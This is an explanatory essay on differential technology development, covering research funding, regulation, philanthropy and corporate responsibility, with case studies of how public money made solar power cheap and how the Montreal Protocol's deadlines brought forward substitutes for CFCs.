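# Steering emerging technologies with research budgets, regulation, philanthropy and corporate responsibility

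## Differential development and the four levers

Differential development is a strategy for reducing the risks of new technology by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters try to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it, so that protections are in use before the dangers they guard against appear. Because the strategy concerns relative speed, a country could pursue it whether its total research spending rose, fell or stayed level. Researchers today discuss it mainly for artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, and they use low-carbon energy as their model case.

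The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argued that in a world of many independent states and patchy surveillance, nobody can reliably prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is good enough for some products, but a single breach could end humanity if the product is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence the rate at which technologies develop and perhaps their sequence. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors ahead of biological weapons. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in the forum essay *Differential technological development*, he wrote that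 it matters when a technology is developed, by whom and in what context, and that "turning funding spigots on or off" can affect all of this.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), a preprint by five authors, four of them at Oxford, was the first full academic treatment of differential development. It placed the idea within responsible innovation, a field of policy research on how to anticipate and shape the effects of new technology. Most efforts in that field had dealt with one technology at a time, but the preprint considered a whole portfolio, in which progress on one technology can lower the risk from another. The first version offered a "principle", but by December 2023 the authors had made the more modest claim that the idea was one lens for generating policy options, which other people would then have to weigh on wider grounds. *Risk-sensitive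 innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024), the version published in the journal *Science and Public Policy*, also changed the name. Every version addressed the groups whose means of influence are the four levers: governments that fund research, regulators, philanthropic funders, and companies that take on social responsibilities.

Economists have a related idea, which *Directed technological change* (2025) traces to the early twentieth century. The paper also describes the idea's recent revival for studying problems such as climate change and the effect of AI on work. Economists in this tradition mostly ask what makes innovation go in one direction rather than another. Differential development is also concerned with which technology comes first.

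### Kinds of technology

In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues define four categories of technology. A risk-increasing technology harms society either insidiously or through its potential to cause a catastrophe. A safety technology reduces that harm by modifying the risky technology, while a defensive technology reduces it without modifying the risky technology. A substitute technology gives similar benefits at less risk. They call the last three "protective technologies".

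In a home, for example, a portable paraffin heater is a risk-increasing technology because it can start a fire. A switch that cuts the flame when the heater tips over is a safety technology. A smoke alarm is a defensive technology, and works whatever started the fire. A hot-water radiator is a substitute because it warms the same room without a flame.

Some cases are harder to classify. In the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which draws partly on the joint paper, Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they leave the basic car unchanged. One could equally call them safety technologies, since the manufacturer builds them into each vehicle. The label matters less than whose cooperation the protection needs. Only the heater's maker can fit a tilt switch, while any household can buy a smoke alarm. Sandberg's example of coded locks on nuclear weapons, which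 the United States began to introduce in the 1960s, shows how much this cooperation can matter. Military resentment delayed their use for years after they became mandatory, and the codes may deliberately have been set to all zeros.

### Foreseeing effects

Sandbrink and colleagues set two conditions for using the strategy. Someone must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and someone must be able to alter its timing relative to other technologies. Both conditions run into a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. Early on, people can still change a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). This is largely because companies, workers and customers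 have by then arranged their affairs around the technology and will defend it.

Failures of foresight are easy to find. Sandberg writes that Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, worked in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors thought the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design the stealth bomber. Even Cold War military censors missed this use, so a grant committee can also miss many uses of the research it reviews.

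Sandberg answers that prediction is easier under some conditions. A risk may follow from a technology's defining feature, as when physicists could tell from the energy of nuclear reactions that a nuclear bomb would be far more powerful than any conventional one. A technology may improve along a smooth trend, so that experience with today's version applies to the next. Or it may spread slowly enough for people to watch its effects and respond, as they did with cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, supports him with a different argument, that new machines often do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process still uses energy and emits chemicals whose behaviour scientists already understand, so regulators can foresee much of the damage without understanding the process itself.

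The article also discusses nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest instance of his dilemma. Operators could not calculate the risk of rare accidents well, but they could build in layers of backup, and the danger was concentrated in a small number of plants with competent staff. The absolute form of the dilemma is therefore wrong, but a milder form holds, and it is most severe where differential development has its most ambitious uses. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators struggle most with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people react to an innovation, and with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. Sandberg likewise thinks differential development is least reliable for general-purpose technologies. Much of the good record also consists of rules that brought harm under control only after damage had been done, and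 the article concedes that this counts as success only where the damage can still be repaired by then.

Sandbrink and colleagues have a better reply to the late half of the dilemma. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) holds that the strategy can still be useful when a harmful technology has already spread widely. Collingridge's difficulty is that an entrenched technology is hard to change. A defence leaves the technology in place and a substitute competes with it, so neither has to begin by persuading its owners to alter it. Developing a substitute early is also close to what Collingridge himself recommended. Genus and Stirling list among his remedies keeping several technical options open, so that society never comes to rely on only one.

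### Changing the order of arrival

Technological determinism, as used here, is the view that technologies arrive whatever anyone does. Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is a related but more cautious claim that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg thinks this is roughly right over the very long run, because the world contains many people, some of them unusual, and the means of building things tend to get cheaper and more widespread.

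But a claim about what people will eventually build leaves open when they will build it and in what order. Sandberg's example of an idea that was eventually built is Charles Babbage's mechanical calculating machine, which Babbage conceived in the 1820s and engineers had largely built by 1991. He adds in a footnote that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have built it. The delay of some 170 years, which engineering did not require, is good evidence that timing depends on money and interest. Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He speculates that earlier vaccines might have spared the Americas terrible epidemics, which shows how much the order of inventions could matter.

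Differential development has limits because some advances depend on earlier ones. Telescopes, for example, had to wait for clear glass. Similarly, nobody can develop a protection far ahead of a hazard if it depends on detailed knowledge of that hazard, as a vaccine against a particular germ does.

Deliberate attempts to slow technologies have had mixed results. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, or when many parties have a say. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but the code spread abroad anyway. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind, before any army had used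 them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Stopping research is also easier than stopping use. Drug laws drastically reduced scientific study of the drugs but left production and consumption widespread, which is nearly the opposite of what a supporter of differential development would want.

Speeding up a technology takes only one willing funder, whereas slowing it down requires nearly everyone to agree. Sandberg explains this through the "unilateralist's curse", which describes situations where one party acting alone can bring about a result for everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful project as worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The same arithmetic favours protective projects, because only one funder has to recognise their value. Acceleration may be expensive,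 though. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each probably advanced their technology by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

### The levers

Legislatures set the totals for government research budgets, and ministries and agencies choose the projects. These budgets suit protective work that has no customers yet. For example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, has funded ways to control, block and reverse gene editing through its Safe Genes programme. A government can also slow a field by refusing grants or attaching conditions to them. Universities respond quickly because academic research follows money "perhaps too readily", as Sandberg puts it. But these measures do not bind other funders. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal funds from research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders continued to support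 embryonic stem cell research, and US states funded it to keep the work from going overseas. When restricted work moves to funders, companies or countries that the restriction does not bind, this is called leakage.

Legislatures, the agencies they empower and, by treaty, groups of states can regulate technology. Regulators can ban, license or limit a technology regardless of who funds it, but only within their borders. They are often most effective when they target a service that many users depend on. A US law of 2006 stopped American banks and card companies from handling online gambling payments, without outlawing the gambling itself, and a market aimed at Americans failed to grow. Regulators can also bring protective technology forward by requiring people to buy it. Technology-forcing regulation goes further by setting a performance standard or phase-out that existing technology cannot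 yet meet at acceptable cost, so companies have to develop something new to comply. Businesses also seek regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it.

Philanthropy is controlled by a small group of donors and foundation trustees, who answer to neither voters nor customers. They can pay early for subjects that governments and companies neglect. One is the theory of differential development, which Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, supported by funding Sandbrink's doctoral research. Donors can do little to slow a technology except withhold their own money, but they can withhold it selectively. Sandbrink (2023), in *Panoptic dual-use management*, his thesis on preventing deliberate pandemics, suggests that funders score virology projects for their potential for misuse and use the score to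 choose between projects near the funding cutoff. This would lose little good science, because the competing projects are nearly equal in merit, and it would give researchers a reason to propose safer work. Public agencies could adopt the same rule.

Corporate responsibility means the measures companies take without being legally required to, and executives and boards control it. They can fund safety features and defensive research, delay or withhold a product, or turn away a customer. They also know about the product before any regulator does. But a company that holds back alone may lose business to one that does not, and the next management can cancel a voluntary measure. Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, sees the general problem as bringing the institutions of a liberal society, "including, crucially, the market", into line with differential development. Laws, liability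 and public purchasing all affect what is profitable, so governments partly determine which voluntary measures a company can afford.

Push funding, such as a grant, pays for research in advance, and the funder bears the loss if nothing comes of it. Pull funding pays for a result or guarantees demand for it, through a prize, for example, or a promise to buy a million doses of a future vaccine. The developer then bears the loss if the work fails, and the funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed. But the funder must be able to specify the result beforehand and check it afterwards. Sandberg sets similar conditions for a successful technological fix. Its effects should be measurable by criteria that few people dispute, and researchers should be improving a technical core that already exists. Where that core doesn't exist, push funding is usually needed first.

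### An illustration of the gap

An intervention can miss its target through spillover as well as leakage. Spillover is progress in one technology caused by work on another, and it does harm when protective work speeds up a hazardous technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that find software flaws for defenders to repair but may also help attackers find flaws to exploit.

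A toy calculation, with invented numbers, shows how these effects combine. Suppose a hazard arrives 6 years before the protection against it, and each year of the gap carries a 5% chance of disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster for all 6 years is 0.95^6, so the total risk is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. If funders bring the protection forward by 2 years and regulators delay the hazard by 1, the gap falls to 3 years and the risk to about 14%. If the protective work also brings the hazard forward by 1 year through spillover, the gap is 4 years and the risk about 19%, so a third of the benefit is lost. Leakage that cancels the regulators' delay would have the same effect. A spillover of 3 years would cancel the benefit entirely.

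The strategy assumes that only the gap between the two technologies affects the risk, so delaying both equally changes nothing. It also assumes that the protection works. If the protection only halves the yearly danger, the remaining 2.5% a year adds up to about 40% over the following twenty years, more than the total risk during the original gap. In that case, improving the protection might be worth more than developing it sooner.

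Some people would use only the accelerating half of the strategy. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a variant called defensive acceleration (d/acc or def/acc), which *Beyond Defensive Technology* lists as a separate theory alongside differential development. It favours speeding up defences over restraining dangerous work. The arithmetic of the 20 laboratories shows the appeal, since a defence can be built without unanimous agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that this approach can suffice, because defences would have to hold in every domain where someone could build a weapon of mass destruction, and some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. The paper grants, however, that defensive acceleration may avert some of the risks. Where no adequate defence is coming, the gap in the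 toy example never closes, and only delaying the hazard gains any time.

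## Solar power: public money builds a substitute

A photovoltaic cell turns sunlight directly into electricity, and a solar panel, or module, holds many such cells in a weatherproof frame. Panels are a substitute for coal and gas power stations because they supply the same electricity without burning fuel. For most of their history they were far too expensive to fill that role. Bistline, reviewing a history of the industry, puts the cost of solar electricity at $300,000 per megawatt-hour in 1957, the year of its first commercial use. (A megawatt-hour runs a one-kilowatt heater for about six weeks.) The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) puts the world average for new solar plants in 2025 at $44. Governments can speed up the development of a substitute by banning what it replaces, as they did with ozone-depleting chemicals, but they mostly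 supported solar with public money.

### Five countries in turn

Gregory Nemet, a policy scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, interviewed 75 people in 18 countries for *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), the history that Bistline reviewed. In his summary of the book, Nemet credits the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China with distinct contributions, roughly in that order.

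Bell Labs, an American corporate laboratory, made the first modern silicon cell in 1954. According to the think tank MacroPolo, the cells had almost no market apart from NASA's satellites. The oil embargo of 1973 gave governments a reason to fund solar power. The United States spent $2 billion on solar research between 1975 and 1985, Nemet told PBS Wisconsin, and the government also bought panels. Federal support waned under President Reagan. Japan had begun its own research programme for similar reasons, and its electronics companies kept selling cells in small specialist markets through the 1980s. In 1994 Japan launched the first major subsidy for rooftop panels, a rebate that shrank on a set schedule.

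Germany followed in 2000 with a feed-in tariff, a form of pull funding that guarantees owners of solar systems a price for each unit of electricity, usually well above what other generators earn. Owners know this price when they decide whether to invest. Nemet writes that the German tariff quadrupled the market for panels, and German firms developed machines that automated panel production.

Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of whom had trained in Australia, then built factories on a far larger scale. City governments were their first backers, offering subsidies, tax breaks and cheap land, partly because officials' careers depended on regional growth. IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* describes how this export industry lost customers when European governments cut their subsidies after the 2009 financial crisis. China's central government rescued the industry by creating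 a market at home, which has been the world's largest since 2013.

Nobody planned this sequence. The United States and Japan wanted to depend less on imported oil, and Chinese cities wanted jobs and exports. Protecting the climate was seldom the main motive. The history supports the point that speeding up a technology takes only one willing funder. When American support declined, Japan kept funding solar power, and Germany and China later spent far more than either earlier programme had.

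### The learning curve

Analysts usually summarise this record with a learning curve, also known as an experience curve, in which cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If C₀ is the cost when the world has made x₀ panels in total, then the cost after x panels is

C(x) = C₀ · (x / x₀)^(−b)

and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Panel costs have fallen by about 20% per doubling since the 1970s, so 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Ten doublings leave 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the first cost. A panel that cost $100 at the start would then cost about $11, after cumulative output had grown 1,024-fold.

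The curve is attractive to a government that wants to speed up a substitute because the early doublings are small. If the world has made 1 megawatt of panels, the next megawatt completes a doubling and cuts their cost by 20%. The tenth doubling takes 512 megawatts. A modest early subsidy could therefore bring a large fall in price when hardly any private customers would buy panels.

That argument works only if higher output causes costs to fall, and one cannot infer that from the curve alone. Causation could run the other way, because people buy more panels when panels get cheaper. Progress outside the industry could also produce the same pattern. Suppose cumulative output doubles every two years, while advances in other industries cut the cost of panels by 10.6% a year regardless of output. Cost then falls by 20% with each doubling, so an analyst who plots cost against output will find a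 perfect 20% learning curve, even though output had no effect on cost. For this reason, Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, rejects learning curves as a way to separate progress that the market induced from progress that would have happened anyway. He adds that Chinese manufacturing subsidies lowered firms' apparent costs, which an analyst could mistake for innovation. Even if higher output did reduce costs, one would still have to show that subsidies increased output.

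### Research money and guaranteed prices

*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) models the cost of a solar module using factors such as the silicon it uses, its efficiency (the share of sunlight it converts) and the size of the factory. The paper applies this model to 1980, 2001 and 2012. Between 1980 and 2012, the cost of a module fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt, in 2015 dollars. Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2%, silicon wafers thinned from 500 to 180 micrometres, and the typical factory grew from 1 megawatt of panels a year to 1,000.

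Dividing the credit among these changes takes care because their effects multiply. Thinner wafers, for instance, save more money when silicon is expensive. The researchers therefore multiply an average of the cost over the period by the logarithm of the ratio between each factor's final and initial values. Between 1980 and 2001 this average was about $12.30 per watt. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, and the logarithm of 13/8 is about 0.49, so the method attributes about $6 of the $25 fall to efficiency.

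They then assigned each change to the kind of activity that had probably produced it. Research and development, public and private together, accounted for 59% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012, economies of scale for 22%, and learning-by-doing, meaning small improvements from repeating routine production, for only 7%. Most of the rest came from other industries, especially computer chip makers, whose rejected silicon the solar industry used for decades.

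Guaranteed prices and other support for demand lower costs by encouraging private research, larger factories and practice on the production line. Kavlak and colleagues could not separate private from public research, so they assumed that each did half, in line with spending. On that assumption, public research produced about 30% of the fall in costs and policies that expanded the market produced about 60% (half of the 59% from research, plus 22% from larger factories and 7% from practice). If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the share from market-expanding policies would drop to 29%. The 60% may also be too high because it credits policy with everything that private manufacturers did, although some of their customers would have bought panels without a subsidy.

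The answer also depends on the period. The shares are calculated from the fall in dollars, so the years before 2001, when research dominated, carry nearly nine-tenths of the weight. From 2001 to 2012 the cost fell by about 11% a year, compared with 9% before, and larger factories alone account for 36% of the later fall. This is roughly what one would expect if research money made solar cells good enough to be worth mass-producing, and guaranteed prices then paid for their mass production.

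Green (2019) objects in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* that the method overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. A cost equation can't capture an event like the training of China's solar entrepreneurs in Australia. The objection weakens any claim that a government could get the same result by repeating the spending, but it doesn't overturn how the method divides credit among the things that did happen.

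Gerarden instead estimated what would have happened without the subsidies. He built a model of competition among 15 manufacturers, which together held about 70% of the market for conventional panels, and fitted it to sales from 2010 to 2015. Without subsidies to buyers, and with technology held fixed, customers would have installed 51% less solar capacity. When the model also allowed firms to invest less in better panels if they expected fewer sales, the shortfall grew to 78%. The difference is the part of the subsidies' effect that came through innovation. However, the only kind of innovation in his model is improved efficiency, which explained between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs in these years.

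Gerarden also found that German subsidies induced manufacturers to improve their panels, and that 86% of the extra adoption resulting from those improvements took place outside Germany. A government that counts only its own citizens' gains will therefore spend too little. But this spillover is useful against a hazard that crosses borders, such as climate change, because one country can pay for a substitute that everyone then uses.

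Chinese cities provide something closer to an experiment, because some of them subsidised solar firms and most did not. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) identified 78 subsidy policies in 43 of China's 358 cities and compared each of these cities with others that had followed similar trends but never offered a subsidy. Solar patenting rose by 64% on average in the subsidised cities. Local subsidies for production and innovation helped local industry more than subsidies for installing panels, which is unsurprising, since households can buy panels made in other cities. The paper uses a model of the national economy to estimate that the policies together caused about half of the fall in solar prices and brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits for each dollar spent.

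They also conclude that innovation subsidies were the most cost-effective kind. This is compatible with Kavlak and colleagues' attribution of 60% of the fall in costs to market policies. Demand subsidies may have caused most of the fall because governments spent so much on them, even though an additional dollar would have achieved more in research. However, the Chinese evidence that innovation subsidies were more cost-effective is indirect. Every city that subsidised innovation also subsidised production, so the effect of innovation subsidies alone comes from the model.

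Some researchers think the Chinese expansion also harmed innovation. *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that cheap Chinese panels undermined promising alternatives to the standard design. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025), a preliminary paper using firms' patent data, also finds that the subsidised competition reduced innovation. If both papers are right, support for mass production advanced one substitute but to some extent held back others that might eventually have been better. Kavlak and colleagues recommend continued public research into other semiconductor materials because silicon panels may reach a point where they can't improve much further.

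### Directed technical change

Learning curves treat progress as a by-product of output. The economic theory of directed technical change starts from what researchers choose to work on. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that makes its final product, Y, from a clean input and a dirty one:

Y = (Y_c^((ε−1)/ε) + Y_d^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

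ε measures how easily producers can replace one input with the other. The inputs are substitutes when ε is above 1, as with solar and coal power. In each period, every scientist picks one of the two sectors and has some chance of improving a machine there by a fixed percentage. If she succeeds, she earns monopoly profit for one period.

Scientists are drawn to the more advanced sector for two reasons. A larger sector has more customers for a better machine, which economists call the market size effect. The same percentage improvement is also worth more on a machine that is already good, because scientists build on past knowledge. A price effect works in the opposite direction, since the less developed input is more expensive and so more profitable to supply. If the inputs are close substitutes, the first two effects outweigh the price effect. Fossil fuels had a head start of more than a century,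 so in the model scientists keep working on them, their lead grows, and the economy ends in environmental disaster.

The same forces mean that support for clean technology can be temporary. A tax on dirty production or a subsidy for clean research moves scientists to clean technology, and once clean machines are far enough ahead, scientists will keep working on them for profit, without help. Starting later means the support has to last longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dirty technology is twice as productive as clean and that whichever one scientists work on improves by 2% a year. If they all switch now, clean technology catches up in 35 years. If they switch in ten years, the gap will have widened to a factor of 2.44 and will take another 45 years to close, so clean technology catches up 20 years later than it would have.

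Acemoglu and colleagues recommend both a carbon tax and research subsidies, because a tax high enough to redirect research on its own would reduce consumption more than the emissions justify. Their optimism that temporary support is enough depends heavily on ε, which measures how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones. If the two are only weak substitutes, the support has to be permanent, and if each needs the other, only an end to growth prevents disaster. They regard renewable energy as highly substitutable for fossil energy if people can store and transport it. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so the case for temporary support depends partly on batteries.

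### Fuel prices and car patents

A well-known test of the theory comes from the car industry. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) counted patents for internal combustion engines as dirty and patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean. To screen out trivial inventions, they included only those patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. The sample covered 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They used fuel prices, which differ between countries largely because of tax, as a proxy for a carbon tax.

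Carmakers sell in many countries, so the fuel price in a firm's home country is a poor guide to the prices it responds to. The researchers therefore built a separate fuel price for each firm, weighting each country's price by the share of the firm's patents taken out there between 1965 and 1985. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, the US price would get two-thirds of the weight and the German price one-third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. Because the weights date from before the study period, later inventions could not affect them.

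When a firm faced a 10% higher fuel price, it filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones in the following year. The study also found path dependence, meaning that past choices shape later ones. A firm with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents later filed about 5.6% more dirty patents but only 1.4% more clean ones. A firm also filed about 2.7% more clean patents if other firms had 10% more clean patents in the countries where its inventors worked.

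The effect on dirty patents is more consistent than the effect on clean ones. When the researchers used fuel taxes alone instead of full prices, a 10% rise was associated with 4% more clean patents and 2.3% fewer dirty ones. Under one alternative statistical method, the clean effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, though the researchers suspect that this method makes assumptions unsuited to their data. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a 2022 review by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, cites ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices beyond the car industry. Both reviewers also worked on the car study.

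Government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean car patents. Aghion and colleagues attribute this to most of the money going to energy efficiency. The subsidies were associated with more patents for fuel-saving combustion engines, so a budget meant for a substitute can end up improving the existing technology instead. These engines burn less fuel per kilometre but also make driving cheaper, so their effect on emissions is ambiguous.

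In a simulation based on these estimates, with fuel prices at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent worldwide increase of 40% in fuel prices brought the crossover forward to 2020. Without path dependence in the simulation, the same increase had much less effect. Accumulated knowledge at first keeps an industry on its old technology, but it amplifies the effect of a policy strong enough to redirect the industry.

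### Costs, deployment and displaced fuel

The $44 per megawatt-hour that IRENA reports for 2025, unchanged from 2024, is a levelised cost, meaning lifetime costs divided by lifetime output. IRENA's *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) reports that new solar power in 2024 was on average 41% cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative. Battery storage costs have fallen by 93% since 2010, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). In very sunny regions, solar power with enough batteries to run around the clock now costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour, against $70 to $85 for new coal power in China and more than $100 for new gas power worldwide. The comparison is less favourable outside those regions, but solar and coal are becoming the close substitutes that the theory of directed technical change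 requires.

The world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, close to two-thirds of it in China. IRENA also notes that renewable sources together overtook coal in installed capacity that year. However, capacity is the most a plant can produce, and solar panels average far less than their maximum because of night and cloud. Solar therefore generates much less electricity than the same capacity of coal plants that run most of the time.

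The amount of fossil fuel that solar power has displaced is harder to establish. IRENA estimates that renewables avoided 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and $480 billion in fossil fuel costs in 2025, but that estimate includes hydropower, wind and other sources, and it assumes that fossil plants would otherwise have generated the same electricity. Under that assumption, if demand grows by 100 units and solar output by 80, solar has avoided 80 units of fossil power even though fossil generation has risen by 20. World coal consumption reached a record in 2024. So far, the evidence that solar power has slowed the growth of fossil fuel use is clearer than the evidence that it has reduced that use, and in some places cheap electricity will have added to total demand.

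Solar power also took six decades to become cheap, by Nemet's count. He considers that too slow a model for climate policy, and his book proposes nine ways governments could have sped it up. The largest sums went to stimulating demand. The US government spent $5.3 billion on solar subsidies in fiscal year 2013 alone, according to figures Gerarden cites, more than twice what it had spent on solar research in the decade after 1975 (without adjusting for inflation). Nemet thinks small nuclear reactors and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air could follow a similar path, because manufacturers can make them in repeated small units and improve each generation, though many other technologies can't be made this way.

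The United States has recently cut its support for solar power. A federal tax credit covered 30% of the cost of a solar system until Congress voted in July 2025 to abolish it for home systems from 2026 and end it early for solar farms. The United States also taxes imported panels. Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs*, found that manufacturers moved production to countries outside the tariffs and that American prices rose relative to other markets. Domestic manufacturers and the Treasury gained modestly, but consumers and the environment lost more, and employment and wages in the US solar industry fell. The average cost of American solar power had risen before the tax change, from $59 to $70 per megawatt-hour in 2024, which PV Tech attributes partly to slow permits and delays in connecting to the grid. China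 now installs most new panels, so these decisions probably affect how soon Americans use cheap solar power more than how far its cost falls.

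## Ozone-depleting chemicals: regulation brings forward substitutes

Governments relied mainly on law to replace chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), whereas they made solar power cheap largely by paying for it. They set dates by which companies had to stop producing CFCs, and the companies developed substitutes to sell instead.

CFCs are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists working for General Motors developed them in the late 1920s to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when a refrigerator leaked. CFCs are barely toxic and do not burn. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners and spray cans, and to blow the bubbles in insulating foam and clean electronic circuits. Decades passed before anyone knew that CFCs did harm.

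The harm comes from the same stability that made them safe in a kitchen. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone (O₃) absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Ultraviolet light there splits a chlorine atom (Cl) from the CFC molecule, and two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

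The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Some CFCs last about a century in the atmosphere, so the ozone layer takes decades to recover after production stops.

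### From a warning to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the first warning that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer in 1974. They based it on laboratory chemistry and a calculation, as nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and many shoppers stopped buying them. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community limited itself to a cap on production capacity and a 30% cut in aerosol use.

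The aerosol bans worked quickly because manufacturers could switch to butane, which was cheaper, or to pumps and roll-ons. But the bans didn't cover refrigerators, foam or solvents, and by the mid-1980s growth in those uses had offset most of the reduction.

In 1985 states agreed to the Vienna Convention, which committed them mainly to research and left specific limits to later protocols, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a survey of treaties that might serve as models for AI. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Scientists were still debating its cause in September 1987, when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels and then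 halve them by the end of the 1990s.

The parties soon tightened these limits. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The treaty now has 198 parties, which have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty.

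### How the deadlines produced substitutes

Technology-forcing regulation sets standards that engineers may not be able to meet. In 1970 the US Congress told carmakers to cut their cars' main exhaust pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, which no existing car could do. Most new American cars in the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, but regulators and Congress postponed the strictest limits several times. A company that expects such delays may spend its money on lobbying instead of research, so a deadline brings substitutes forward only if companies believe it will be enforced.

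By this standard the aerosol bans were not technology-forcing, since the alternatives were already on sale. The 50% cut of 1987 was a mixed case, because users could meet part of it by giving up CFC sprays in Europe and recycling solvents. The 1990 decision to end production was clearly technology-forcing, because several important uses, including car air conditioning, still had no substitute in commercial production.

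Chemical companies had looked for substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s and then largely shelved the work. The candidates would have cost several times as much, and no refrigerator maker would pay extra while CFCs were legal. A binding limit made CFCs scarcer and more expensive, and meant that customers would have to buy something else. Because every producer faced a limit, a company that invested in a substitute had less reason to fear that a rival would undercut it with CFCs. The effect resembled pull funding, except that customers paid instead of taxpayers.

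Companies then developed substitutes quickly. Competing producers shared the cost of toxicity tests, and in 1990 the British company ICI opened a commercial plant to make a new refrigerant, HFC-134a. Electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or use solder that needed no cleaning, sometimes at lower cost.

Cheaper substitutes made stricter limits acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kilogram of CFCs does $5 of damage, and that replacing it costs $2 in the easier half of its uses and $8 in the harder half. Governments that weigh costs against benefits will agree to a 50% cut but reject a full phase-out. If the 50% cut leads companies to develop a substitute that costs $4 per kilogram in the harder uses, a full phase-out becomes worthwhile. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, a study by the economist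 Eugenie Dugoua, draws this lesson from the Montreal Protocol, which she describes as a "low-ambition but binding agreement".

The falling cost of avoiding the damage was only part of the reason for the tightening. Estimates of the damage also rose. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the Northern Hemisphere, and by then aircraft measurements had linked the Antarctic hole to chlorine.

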